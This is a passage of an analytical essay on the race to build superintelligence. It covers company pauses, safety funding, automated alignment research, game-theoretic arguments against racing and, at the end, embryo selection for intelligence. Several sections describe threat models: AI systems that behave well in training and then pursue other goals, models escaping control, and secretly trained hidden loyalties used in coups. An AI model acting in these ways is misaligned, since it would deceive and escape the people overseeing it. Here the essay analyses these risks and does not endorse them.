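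Amodei would use up the lead to go slowly, but President Trump spoke of keeping it. AP reports him saying that the United States was ahead of China and that he wanted to "keep it that way". Later that day Trump denied that he was downplaying the risks, and on 29 September he presented a voluntary "Accord on Super Intelligence", which Amodei, Musk, Zuckerberg and three other executives signed. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the accord calls for companies to have internal controls, an internal team to check them, an outside auditor and a board committee. These measures come close to Amodei's first step, but none of them limits how fast a company may go.

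Commentators disagreed mainly about the size of the lead. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, argues that the plan would endanger both ways of winning: reaching superintelligence first and supplying the open-weight models (which anyone can download and modify) that everyone else builds on. He says China already leads in open-weight models, and that Amodei's rules would hold back American ones because nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. Alberto Romero, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is too far behind for the West to lose its lead through pacing, though he notes that Chinese state media took the essay as an attempt to hold China back. Mowshowitz also thinks the lead is larger than Amodei does, and doubts that China would push the frontier much further alone if America slowed down. If he is right,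 the United States could slow down for longer than its lead in months suggests.

### Whether leaders spend their lead

The argument so far assumes that a leader will give up some of its lead when it needs to slow down. No country has yet done so with AI, but some companies have had the chance.

Anthropic's record offers evidence on both sides. Its 2023 safety policy committed it to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle, whatever its competitors did. In February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that if careful developers stopped while others went on, the least careful would set the pace. This is the race argument applied to companies, and it may well be true. But a company that had promised to use its lead to slow down withdrew that promise as the race became closer, which is when such a promise matters most.

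In the same months, Anthropic was giving up part of a lead in another way. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei as saying that the company held back its Mythos model from February to June, and that it probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result. But a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one, so holding back a release loses sales and reputation without necessarily slowing research.

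OpenAI has paused some of its research twice. On 18 August, according to Axios, it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn by trial and error. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), by OpenAI, describes a second pause, from 20 September to 1 October, in training and evaluating its most capable models, after a research model had gained limited access to the internet. OpenAI seems to have used the time well. Its most advanced training now runs with no live internet access, and a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt. But the two pauses add up to less than four weeks, and OpenAI took them after its systems had misbehaved, whereas Aschenbrenner and Amodei want a leader to slow down before something goes wrong.

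On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". By 24 November the organisers had counted more than 1,000 signatories, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and Max Tegmark. The signatories accused Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February.

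Twelve days later, Amodei (2026) defended Anthropic's strategy in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He denies that the company is rushing to build safe AI before others can build unsafe AI. He writes that it is trying to set an example that competitors will have to follow, and that this works better when Anthropic is ahead. He admits that "being ahead also accelerates the field", that Anthropic has made mistakes in handling this tension, and that the choices are now harder. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes AI can be built safely. He says Anthropic would stop if he no longer believed that. Mowshowitz asks whether he would want a pause that included everyone. This is a good question because only the first of his three reasons concerns a lead.

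The second essay also announced a new delay. Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model back by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment. Amodei said that no particular incident had prompted the delay, which makes it the clearest case so far of a leading company slowing its research as a precaution. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company was also moving more than 100 additional employees to safety projects.

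Tech Trenches objects that outsiders cannot check either date, and that Anthropic alone decides when the work is good enough to continue. But Anthropic had also mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its share sale, where a false statement would carry legal risk, so even Tech Trenches believes there was some delay. It is less clear how much the delay set Anthropic back. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, although funds that track a share index also had to buy them that day. Even if all progress at Anthropic had stopped for those six weeks, a year at the faster pace METR measured would still contain about 92 weeks of progress at the old pace.

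Amodei doesn't claim that voluntary delays are enough, since one careless company could put everyone at risk. He wants a law that would let regulators block the training or release of unsafe models, and would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to help develop its successors. For now, Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own, with an exception for safety work.

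## The case for investing in safety whoever gets there first

If somebody will build superintelligence in any case, as the first premise of the race argument holds, that alone is a good reason to fund safety research. When nobody knows which country or company will get there first, methods that any of them could use to keep control of their systems will be useful whoever does. Hawking drew much the same conclusion in 2014. This case for safety research doesn't depend on how long a winner would stay dominant, what China is planning or whether treaties work.

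The invented odds from the first section illustrate why many people could support investing in safety. A nation that held back faced a 10% chance of losing control, a 50% chance of its rival winning and a 40% chance of winning itself. Suppose that shared safety methods halve the chance of losing control and the other two chances rise in proportion, to about 53% and 42%. That is an improvement unless the rival's victory would be nearly twice as bad as losing control, or worse. People who disagree about racing could therefore agree to fund safety research, provided that it works and the winner uses it.

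### Why builders underfund it

Economists call something a public good if one person's use of it leaves just as much for everyone else and it is hard to stop anyone from using it. A published method for detecting when an AI model is lying fits this description. Suppose it would cost $100 million to develop and be worth $30 million to each of five companies. Together they would gain $150 million, but no single company will spend $100 million to gain $30 million. Competition makes the problem worse, because a company gains no advantage over its rivals from a method they can all use. Companies also have little reason to count the benefits to people who aren't their customers. Similarly, a government that counts only its own citizens will undervalue the research because much of the benefit goes to people in other countries.

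Companies have commercial reasons to fix some safety failures themselves, such as a coding assistant that deletes customers' files. They have less reason to study failures that have not yet lost anyone a sale, and together they spend little on outside research. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading AI companies, reported in *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* that it had given 11 grantees a little over $5 million. OpenAI promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a British-led fund for independent research, and acknowledged in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that no single organisation can ensure that AGI is safe. The fund had reached £27 million, including money from other companies, charities and governments, by the time it chose its first 60 projects, according to the AI Security Institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

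Some governments have paid more. BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio's LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* describes a grant of 300 million Canadian dollars to a non-profit building an AI system to monitor other AI systems. Neither country has a company among the leaders in AI, but both would suffer from an accident elsewhere, so they have reason to pay for precautions. The grant also served a more ordinary motive, with Canada's AI minister praising the project for strengthening the country's "sovereign AI capacity".

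### Getting protection first

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones, especially where human extinction is at stake. Even people who doubt that a technology can be stopped permanently can support this, because the order in which technologies arrive still matters. A vaccine, for example, does much more good before an epidemic than after it. One country or charity can also speed up protective work without waiting for others to agree, but it can rarely slow a dangerous technology that way.

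It isn't always clear which work is protective. An AI model that can find flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who exploit them. In *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026), the American AI company Thinking Machines Lab suggests that some skills, such as detecting attacks, help defenders more, while others, such as evading detection, help attackers more. It offers researchers up to $50,000 in computing credits for safety projects, including attempts to train a model in the defensive skills while barely improving the offensive ones. If the two sets of skills can't be separated, Bostrom's proposal will be much less useful for this kind of AI.

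Researchers can also reduce the alignment tax, which is the extra money, compute or time needed to build a safe system instead of an unsafe one, or the performance lost by doing so. A company with a three-month lead can't be both safe and first if safety takes six months, but it can if somebody publishes a method that takes one month. With a smaller tax, companies gain less by skipping safety, although the rival is still tempted to skip that month to catch up, and racing may make both companies less careful in general.

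### How much people spend

The grants listed in Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) add up to about $570 million for AI safety in 2025 and an expected $1.85 billion in 2026. Manifund, a platform for charitable funding, built its list from public records and its own estimates. The totals count some money twice, because funders give to one another, and they include a little spending on other causes. They leave out most government money and all of AI companies' spending on their own safety teams. More than half of the 2026 total comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it reported committing $351 million to technical AI safety, security and the training of new researchers in 2025, and expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

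The most commonly quoted figure for capability spending is the capital spending of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. It was $360 billion in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Big Tech commits at least $610 billion to AI*, and may reach $740 billion in 2026, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a Russian-language summary of a *Financial Times* report. That is roughly 640 times the safety grants in 2025 and 400 times in 2026. But Day and Bang's *AI race sends Big Tech's capital spending to stratospheric high* (2026) explains that the money pays for data centres, chips, cables and backup generators, and much of that equipment serves existing customers instead of making AI more capable. The figure also excludes salaries and all spending by other companies.

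The research group Epoch AI estimates from press reports that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training models in 2025, out of total expenses of about $9.7 billion. That is about seven times as much as all the funders on Manifund's list gave to AI safety that year. Some of that training was meant to make the models safer, and neither count includes a total for safety work inside the companies. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don't*, Olson (2026) made a rough estimate from staff numbers that March and thought that everyone working on safety might fit on one transatlantic flight. The number has probably grown since, if only because Anthropic moved staff to safety work in November.

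Outside funding more than tripled in a year, so money may no longer be the main shortage. According to *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance over the next several years, but very few people are qualified to find and vet projects for them. This was a recruitment post for Coefficient Giving, though it fits with the rapid growth in funding.

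### What safety rules would cost the United States

Opponents of safety regulation often say that it would make America lose its lead over China. In late 2025, the blogger Scott Alexander tried to estimate how much of the lead would be lost in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. He started from America's roughly ten-to-one advantage in compute, which he thought amounted to a lead of one to two years. He then looked at the main American safety bills of the time, which would have required the largest companies to publish their safety policies, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results.

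Alexander guessed that the testing would cost a company about $25 million, or 0.1% of the at least $25 billion needed to train OpenAI's next major model. People at AI companies told him that delay and complexity would matter more, and suggested putting the total burden at 1% of training costs. He allowed perhaps another 1% for the requirements he expected next, outside audits and chips that report their location. If training costs 2% more, an American company that could have trained a model 10 times as large as China's best can train one about 9.8 times as large. Alexander converted this loss of compute into time and estimated that the rules would set the United States back only three to six days.

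Alexander's assumption of a ten-to-one advantage is the easiest to attack, but it matters least. He cites an estimate that selling advanced chips to China could reduce the advantage to about two to one, and the Trump administration has since become willing to sell some. Even then, a 2% increase in costs would set American companies back by only a few days. The number and cost of the rules matter more. Alexander also considers a case in which each rule costs ten times what he estimates and there are ten of them. That would double the cost of training, which would cut a tenfold advantage to fivefold and eliminate a twofold one.

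Alexander's estimate is weakest on delay, because he treats it as a small addition to the training budget. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days between models. That is at least ten times as long as Alexander's three to six days, and a large part of the lead Amodei estimates America has. Alexander was right that the 2025 bills would hardly affect the race, but his arithmetic can't justify a slowdown.

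### What the money has bought

Much of the new money is too recent to have produced results. Coefficient Giving's largest grant for alignment research dates only from July 2026, and $52 million of it depends on how well Resolution, the recipient, recruits and how much compute it needs (Resolution, *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*). The most striking results so far come from inside a company. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8 could do alignment research by itself.

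Chen and colleagues chose ten common failures, including deception, flattery and helping with harmful requests, and gave each to a team of five AI agents. Each agent read the published research, proposed a way to retrain a small model, and retrained it for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate program scored the retrained model on several benchmarks (standard tests), and the agent repeated the process for up to 48 hours. The agents could not see the test questions or copy answers from a stronger model. They were also disqualified from using any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, so the winning methods had a low alignment tax, at least on those three measures.

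For all ten failures, the top method improved the model's score on an extra benchmark that the agents did not know about. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. On the seven failures for which experienced human researchers had proposed ideas, the agents beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favored the agents, because the 28 humans had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not test or revise it, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour, compared with $150 an hour for the humans.

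In a further trial, a slightly less capable model, Claude Sonnet 5, worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 for about 60 hours. It raised its alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. The early version had already had some safety training, and the score covers only the ten failures, so this is some way from automating the whole job. Still, the winning method needed only about 2,400 training examples, which is impressive given that developers of other models have published methods that use hundreds of thousands.

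All of this depended on having good tests, and there may be none for the most worrying failures. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Aleksandr Bowkis and three co-authors argue that much alignment research consists of tasks that are hard to check, such as deciding whether a set of experiments really shows that a system is safe. AI agents could produce convincing work on these tasks with mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident in a system that they had failed to align. Sharing methods makes this worse, because a hidden flaw in a method would spread to every developer who adopts it.

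There is some evidence that models have poor judgment about research. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked experienced safety researchers to score research proposals, discuss their disagreements in pairs and then revise their scores. They kept 92 pairs of proposals in which the researcher felt confident and one proposal was clearly ahead. They estimated that another researcher would pick the same winner 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, did so 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The study measured agreement with experts, who can all be wrong, and Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap. But in August 2026, AI could not yet relieve the shortage of people who can judge which projects to fund.

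### Faster AI and stronger rivals

Safety research can make AI more capable as well as safer. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, began partly as alignment research and then helped turn language models into products such as ChatGPT. Chen and colleagues' system could have a similar effect. It searches for training methods that raise a score, and they have published the code, so someone else could replace the safety tests with capability tests.

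Whether such work is worthwhile depends on how much protection it adds compared with how much it speeds up AI development. Someone who accepts the first premise should think a method worth using if it brings superintelligence forward by a month but saves a year of alignment work. People who think the world could still decide not to build superintelligence should be more reluctant, because AI development will be harder to stop as AI becomes more useful. Protecting models from theft and testing them for dangerous abilities add little to capability, so both groups can support them.

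Sharing safety methods may also help a rival. A Chinese company that gets them free can spend more of its money on capability, and an aligned system does what its builders want, which could include helping a dictator stay in power. But if the rival's system escapes control, people everywhere are in danger. Suppose, in the invented example, sharing the methods also moves 3 percentage points from the nation's chance of victory to the rival's. Sharing is still the better choice for anyone who thinks losing control would be at least 1.2 times as bad as the rival's victory. Someone who fears permanent tyranny as much as extinction would reasonably refuse to share.

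Developers in both countries could probably use much of the research. The ten failures that the AI agents reduced were in models from American and Chinese developers, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen. Some funders already support safety work in China. One is the Astralis Foundation, which plans to give about $100 million across its programmes in Asia and Europe in 2026, according to Manifund. None of this requires sharing a powerful model or the chips to train one. Alexander thinks some safety measures could even widen the American lead. For example, SB 53, a Californian law, makes large developers report how they protect unreleased models from theft, and chips that transmit their location would be harder to smuggle into China.

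## The case that no nation should get there first

Some people think the race is not worth winning. When the commission that advises Congress on China proposed a Manhattan Project for AGI in 2024, Max Tegmark replied that "an AGI race is a suicide race", according to Common Dreams' *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026). An executive order of November 2025 still compared America's task in AI to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. If Tegmark is right, the fourth premise of the race argument is badly wrong, because racing adds far more danger than it removes, even for the winner.

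Katzke and Futerman set out this view most systematically in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024). For the sake of argument, they accept Aschenbrenner's assumptions about how soon superintelligence will arrive and how powerful it will be, then try to show that under those assumptions a race defeats its own purpose.

### How the trap works

Their argument has six steps:

1. A nation has reason to race only if superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage, and only if rival governments understand this and act to protect their own survival.
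2. A system that powerful could also overwhelm the country that built it, and rapid progress would leave little time to learn how to control it.
3. A rival that sees such a system coming has reason to attack before it is ready.
4. The few people in charge of the system could use it against their fellow citizens.
5. A race is therefore most dangerous in exactly the circumstances that make it attractive, and both countries would be better off if neither built superintelligence.
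6. Since both prefer that outcome, each will hold back if it has enough reason to trust the other.

Katzke and Futerman think the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive advantage only if that advantage arrived suddenly, because rivals could respond to slow progress by building their own systems or by interfering. Superintelligence would also have to defeat nuclear weapons. If either condition fails, coming second is tolerable and there is little reason to race. They don't object to a country seeking a general lead in technology, so their argument does not apply to David Sacks's hope that the world will run on American chips and models.

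### Losing control of the winning system

Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely people are to lose control of superintelligence. They argue that losing control would be both more likely and more harmful if superintelligence is as powerful as those who favor racing believe. An ordinary AI system that escaped control might cause an expensive accident, but one that could defeat the armed forces of every other great power could also defeat those of its own country.

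The likelihood rises because the winning system would have to be far ahead of every army and all other advanced AI, which probably requires very fast recursive self-improvement. Control methods that worked on one model might fail on a far more capable successor, and researchers would have little time to find new ones. The claim about harm is hard to dispute, but the claim about likelihood is weaker, since someone who expects alignment methods to keep working as models improve has less reason to worry about speed.

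*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) adds that a race would undermine the research meant to make AGI safe. If racing doubles the speed of development, safety researchers have only half as long to study each generation of models before the next one replaces it. Much of their work is testing whether a model is dangerous. A test is useful only if the developer can stop when the model fails it, and stopping is hardest in a race.

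In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further, arguing that superintelligence built with methods like today's would kill everyone, whichever country built it. Training rewards a system for what it does, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour, and developers can't yet tell which goals they have created. A system could behave well throughout training and pursue something else once nobody can stop it. It would not need to hate people to kill them. Rendall and colleagues quote Hawking's comparison with someone who floods an anthill by building a hydroelectric dam.

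Most estimates are lower. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton puts the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10–20%, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues cite, 40% of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI systems would emerge by 2043. People might catch such a system while it was still weak, so the survey result is not an estimate of extinction. But even a 10% chance of extinction is a very large risk to take to win.

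### Provoking an attack

Suppose the United States is close to building a system that could disable China's nuclear weapons. Chinese leaders would have to decide whether to stop it while they still could. Katzke and Futerman suggest that China might strike American data centres and chip factories with cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even small nuclear weapons. A full nuclear war would be as bad for China as domination by the United States, but its leaders might hope that a limited attack would not escalate into one.

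Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States could escape this danger and argue that none supports racing. China might not understand what superintelligence would mean, but then it would not be racing, and America would have no need to race either. America might keep its project secret, but satellites can see large data centres, and Soviet spies infiltrated even the original Manhattan Project. Or China might not attack because it expects to win, but then the race would be so close that neither side could spare any time for safety.

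This is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to use part of a lead to work on alignment, because a lead long enough for that may also be long enough to frighten the rival into attacking. Better security would stop China from erasing the lead by stealing American models, but it would also give China more reason to use force. Rendall and colleagues add that Aschenbrenner assumes America could finish without a war and then intimidate or disarm China with acceptable losses.

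They are less sure than Katzke and Futerman that a rival would attack. Political leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until very late, cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power bombing another for running computers. But the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba, and a government might take the same risk if it could see a rival's AI rapidly improving itself. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a place where a war could start.

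A race could also lead to war even if nobody deliberately tries to stop it. Rendall and colleagues point out that nobody can count AI capabilities the way they count missiles, so two governments could both expect to win the same war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum worry that AI will help armies find nuclear submarines and will shorten the time leaders have to decide. A government that believed, even wrongly, that the other side could destroy its weapons in a first strike might be quicker to launch them in a crisis.

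### Power over one's own citizens

Aschenbrenner and Anthropic fear that AI would strengthen dictatorship in China. Katzke and Futerman think it could also bring dictatorship to the United States. A company, a project leader or a part of the security services that controlled superintelligence would have as great an advantage over other Americans as the United States would have over other countries. They conclude that a successful American project would probably undermine the democracy it was meant to defend.

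Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain how this could happen in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), written for the Oxford research group Forethought. Someone who wants to seize power has always needed many people to cooperate, and AI could replace most of them. A president might fill the armed forces and civil service with AI systems that obey the president personally. An employee of an AI company might secretly train a model to serve one person, and that model might pass the loyalty on when it helps build its successors. Or a few people might keep the best models to themselves and use them to plan a coup and carry out cyberattacks.

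Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose rules against AI systems helping with coups, audits that look for hidden loyalties, and sharing access to powerful models among several institutions. A country could adopt all of these and still build superintelligence, so the danger of a coup at home is not in itself a reason not to build it. But audits and shared access need time and some openness, so the danger is a strong reason not to race in secret. Katzke and Futerman also suspect that no institution could keep superintelligence within democratic limits. This claim has less support, since their argument rests mainly on how much power would be at stake, and that power could still be divided.

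Alignment would not solve this problem, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that misuse may become more likely as the danger of AI escaping control recedes. They list five ways in which advanced AI could kill at least 100 million people or do comparable harm: AI takeover, misuse, preventive war, a series of shocks that causes society to break down, and a gradual transfer of decisions to AI, under competitive pressure, until people have no real say. Solving alignment would directly remove only the danger of takeover, so a nation that won the race with an aligned system would still face the other four, some of them for decades.

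### Whether both countries would hold back

Katzke and Futerman say a race between two countries is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back as long as the other does too. In their example, both countries score 10 if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it scores 2 and the other scores 0. People who think a race is inevitable often describe it instead as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

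With these scores, a country should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will do the same. Because this requires little trust, an agreement could work even if inspectors missed some cheating. But the result depends on the low score for racing alone. Someone who thinks winning is nearly as good as mutual restraint, and scores it at 9.5 instead of 2, would need to be at least two-thirds sure that the rival will hold back before choosing to do the same. Katzke and Futerman choose a low score because they think the winner would still face an attack, an uncontrollable system or a tyranny at home, so their argument holds only if those dangers are as great as they say.

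Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach the same conclusion by changing the scores in the prisoner's dilemma one at a time. At first, each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. They then lower the score for a mutual race to 1 because of its dangers, and the score for racing alone to 3 because a lead in AI might not bring lasting dominance.

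At that point, racing and holding back score the same if the rival holds back, and racing scores better if the rival races. Holding back becomes the better response to a rival who holds back only after they raise the score for mutual restraint to 5 to reflect the benefits of cooperation. Their case therefore depends as much on the fifth premise of the race argument, that no agreement would do better, as on the fourth. They could have relied less on cooperation by also lowering the lone racer's score to reflect the risk of losing control, which remains when a rival drops out.

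They also decline to say what a nation should do if its rival is certain to race, the case that most worries Aschenbrenner. They reply that no rival is certain to race, and that a nation which races makes its rival more likely to do so.

Rendall and colleagues add the simpler risk of being overtaken to the risks of war and losing control. At most one country can win, and it may not be the one that started the race. If the United States provokes China into a serious effort that China would not otherwise have made, the United States could create the rival it fears and lose to it.

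*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Leonard Dung co-wrote three of these four papers, so they are less independent than they may look.

### The Statement on Superintelligence

The best-known public demand for a halt is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, launched on 22 October 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban*, 2025). Its signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is "broad scientific consensus that ..." and "strong public buy-in".

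The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported more than 50,000 signatures and called the signatories the broadest group ever to sign an open letter on AI safety. The institute later counted 71,390, including 5,000 from a petition by the campaign group Ekō. The signatories include the AI pioneers Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon, and Susan Rice, who advised Obama on national security. Two of Hawking's co-authors from 2014, Stuart Russell and Frank Wilczek, also signed, and the third, Tegmark, is president of the institute.

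The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), also reports an American poll. In the poll, 64% said that nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable, and 5% supported the current unregulated development. Tegmark concluded that 95% of Americans "don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll doesn't quite show that, because someone can want regulation and still want America to win.

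Russell says the proposal is "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures. In practice it would be a moratorium, since all work on superintelligence would have to stop until the conditions were met. Developers would have to show that their systems are safe, instead of critics having to show that they are dangerous. The two conditions deal with different dangers. A system that a dictator could control perfectly might satisfy the scientists, so protection against misuse depends largely on public consent.

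The signatories do not say how broad the consensus must be, which countries' citizens must consent, who would enforce the prohibition, or what one country should do if another refuses to stop. An American could sign the statement in good faith and still want the United States to race if China did.

### When the gamble is still rational

Katzke and Futerman themselves describe a case in which a government would choose to build a superintelligent system. In it, the United States is about to finish one and thinks it has a 90% chance of controlling it. The United States also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20% chance that China will build one, which would end in either loss of control or Chinese domination. A government that considers these two outcomes equally bad will build, because building carries a 10% chance of disaster, compared with 20% if it stops.

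If we treat the two disasters separately, the result depends heavily on the other estimates. If China would also have a 10% chance of losing control, stopping leaves a 2% chance that China loses control and an 18% chance of a Chinese victory. If the United States builds, there is a 10% chance of losing control. Building is therefore better unless losing control is more than 2.25 times as bad as a Chinese victory. But if an American victory also has a 20% chance of ending in a tyranny as bad as a Chinese victory, building brings an 18% chance of tyranny too, and the United States takes on the extra risk of losing control for no benefit.

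The table repeats the calculation with other invented figures. It leaves out war and assumes both countries would be equally likely to lose control.

| Chance that whoever builds it loses control | Chance that the rival builds it if the nation stops | Chance that the nation's own victory ends in tyranny | Building is better if losing control is less than this many times as bad as tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|
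| 10% | 20% | 0% | 2.25 |
| 10% | 20% | 20% | never better |
| 10% | 90% | 20% | 63 |
| 50% | 90% | 20% | 7 |
| 95% | 90% | 20% | 0.37 |

The case for stopping depends heavily on how likely the rival is to build superintelligence anyway. If that chance is 90%, a nation that stops hardly reduces the danger of losing control, because its rival will almost certainly take the same risk. Building may then be rational even if the system has a 50% chance of escaping control. Stopping becomes the better choice only when loss of control is nearly as certain as Yudkowsky and Soares believe. In the last row, stopping is better unless tyranny is almost three times as bad as losing control. This is why most people who reject getting there first want everyone to stop, not just their own country.

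Supporters and opponents of racing tend to disagree about whether the rival would respond to restraint and whether their own institutions could keep a victory from becoming dangerous. They also disagree about the risk of losing control, which some critics of a prohibition deny exists. Persuasion's *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence* calls the assumptions behind the fear of extinction "fatally flawed" and argues that AI is more likely to save humanity, for example by designing a universal vaccine. That is a good reason to build AI for medicine, but many signatories of the statement also want such tools and doubt that they require superintelligence.

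The remaining disagreement is about values. During the Second World War, the physicist Arthur Compton considered whether the first atomic test might set fire to the atmosphere. He said it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Cold War hawks who said "Better dead than Red" made the opposite choice. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, fear that officials in an AI race would accept a double-digit risk of losing control to avoid falling behind. In 2026 Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, warned against a "handover" of society to AI and urged his industry to stop assuming that superintelligence is inevitable.

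Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the gamble "global Russian roulette" because several governments may take it. If two countries each accept an independent 10% risk of losing control, the chance that at least one does is 19%. With five countries, it is 41%. A winner with a decisive strategic advantage could prevent later gambles by stopping everyone else's projects, but it would have to use the kind of power that gave its rivals a reason to attack.

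## The same argument applied to enhanced humans

Nick Bostrom applied the race argument to human enhancement in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He wrote that once some countries raise their children's intelligence and the results begin to show, other countries face the prospect of becoming "cognitive backwaters" that lose economic, scientific and military contests. Hawking had predicted only that somebody would create enhanced people, while Bostrom adds competition between nations. The argument's strength depends on how much anyone can raise a child's intelligence, and how soon.

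### Choosing between embryos

Embryo selection is the method already on sale. In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and usually transfer one embryo at a time to the womb. Before the transfer, a company can read the DNA of a few cells from each embryo. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, so the company adds up their estimated effects to give each embryo a polygenic score, and the parents begin with the embryo that scores highest. Nobody changes any DNA, so the child has only genes that its parents already carried. In 2021, the American company Genomic Prediction announced the first baby chosen by such a score, according to *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection*.

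A short formula gives the average benefit:

expected gain = E(n) × s

E(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution, where n is the number of embryos. In other words, it is how far above average the best of n embryos is likely to be, in standard deviations. The other term, s, is the spread (standard deviation) of the predictor among siblings. IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points in the whole population, but siblings have only about half as much genetic variance as unrelated people. If a score explains a share R² of the differences in IQ between people, then

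s = 15 × √(R² ÷ 2).

*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2014) uses a spread of 7.5 points, which corresponds to a score that explains half of the differences in IQ. No such score existed in 2014, and none exists now. For ten embryos, E(n) is 1.54, so the expected gain would be 1.54 × 7.5, or about 11.5 points. The blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) compares this gain to the difference between a clerical and a professional job.

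Real scores have done much worse. In *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (2019), Karavani and colleagues calculated that selecting embryos with the technology of the time would add about 2.5 IQ points on average. The formula gives roughly the same gain for a score that explains 4% of the differences in IQ, with five embryos to choose from. They also tested the method on height in large families, where the child with the highest score was usually not the tallest.

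*Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, a sceptical newsletter post, estimates a maximum gain of 6 IQ points from using a genetic score to select among ten embryos. It assumes that no score built from common genetic variants could explain more than 14% of the differences in IQ, the share those variants explained in a study of siblings. The post points out that one person's IQ typically changes by 8 points between two tests a month apart.

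In September 2026 Nucleus Genomics, a New York company backed by Peter Thiel's Founders Fund, announced a score it said could "optimize embryo DNA for 14 IQ points". Freedom Bunker's *AI Designer Babies?* (2026) explains that 14.3 points is the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores in a batch of ten. Parents who skip the test get an average embryo, not the worst one, so the gain is half that, about 7 points. With five embryos, a more typical number, the gain is about 5 points.

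| Embryos | Score explains 4% (about the 2019 level) | Score explains 14% (the sceptical limit) | Score explains 19% (Nucleus, 2026) | Score explains 50% (Shulman and Bostrom) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 2.6 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 4.6 | 5.4 | 8.7 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 6.1 | 7.1 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 5.3 | 10.0 | 11.6 | 18.8 |

*Expected gain in IQ points, from the formula.*

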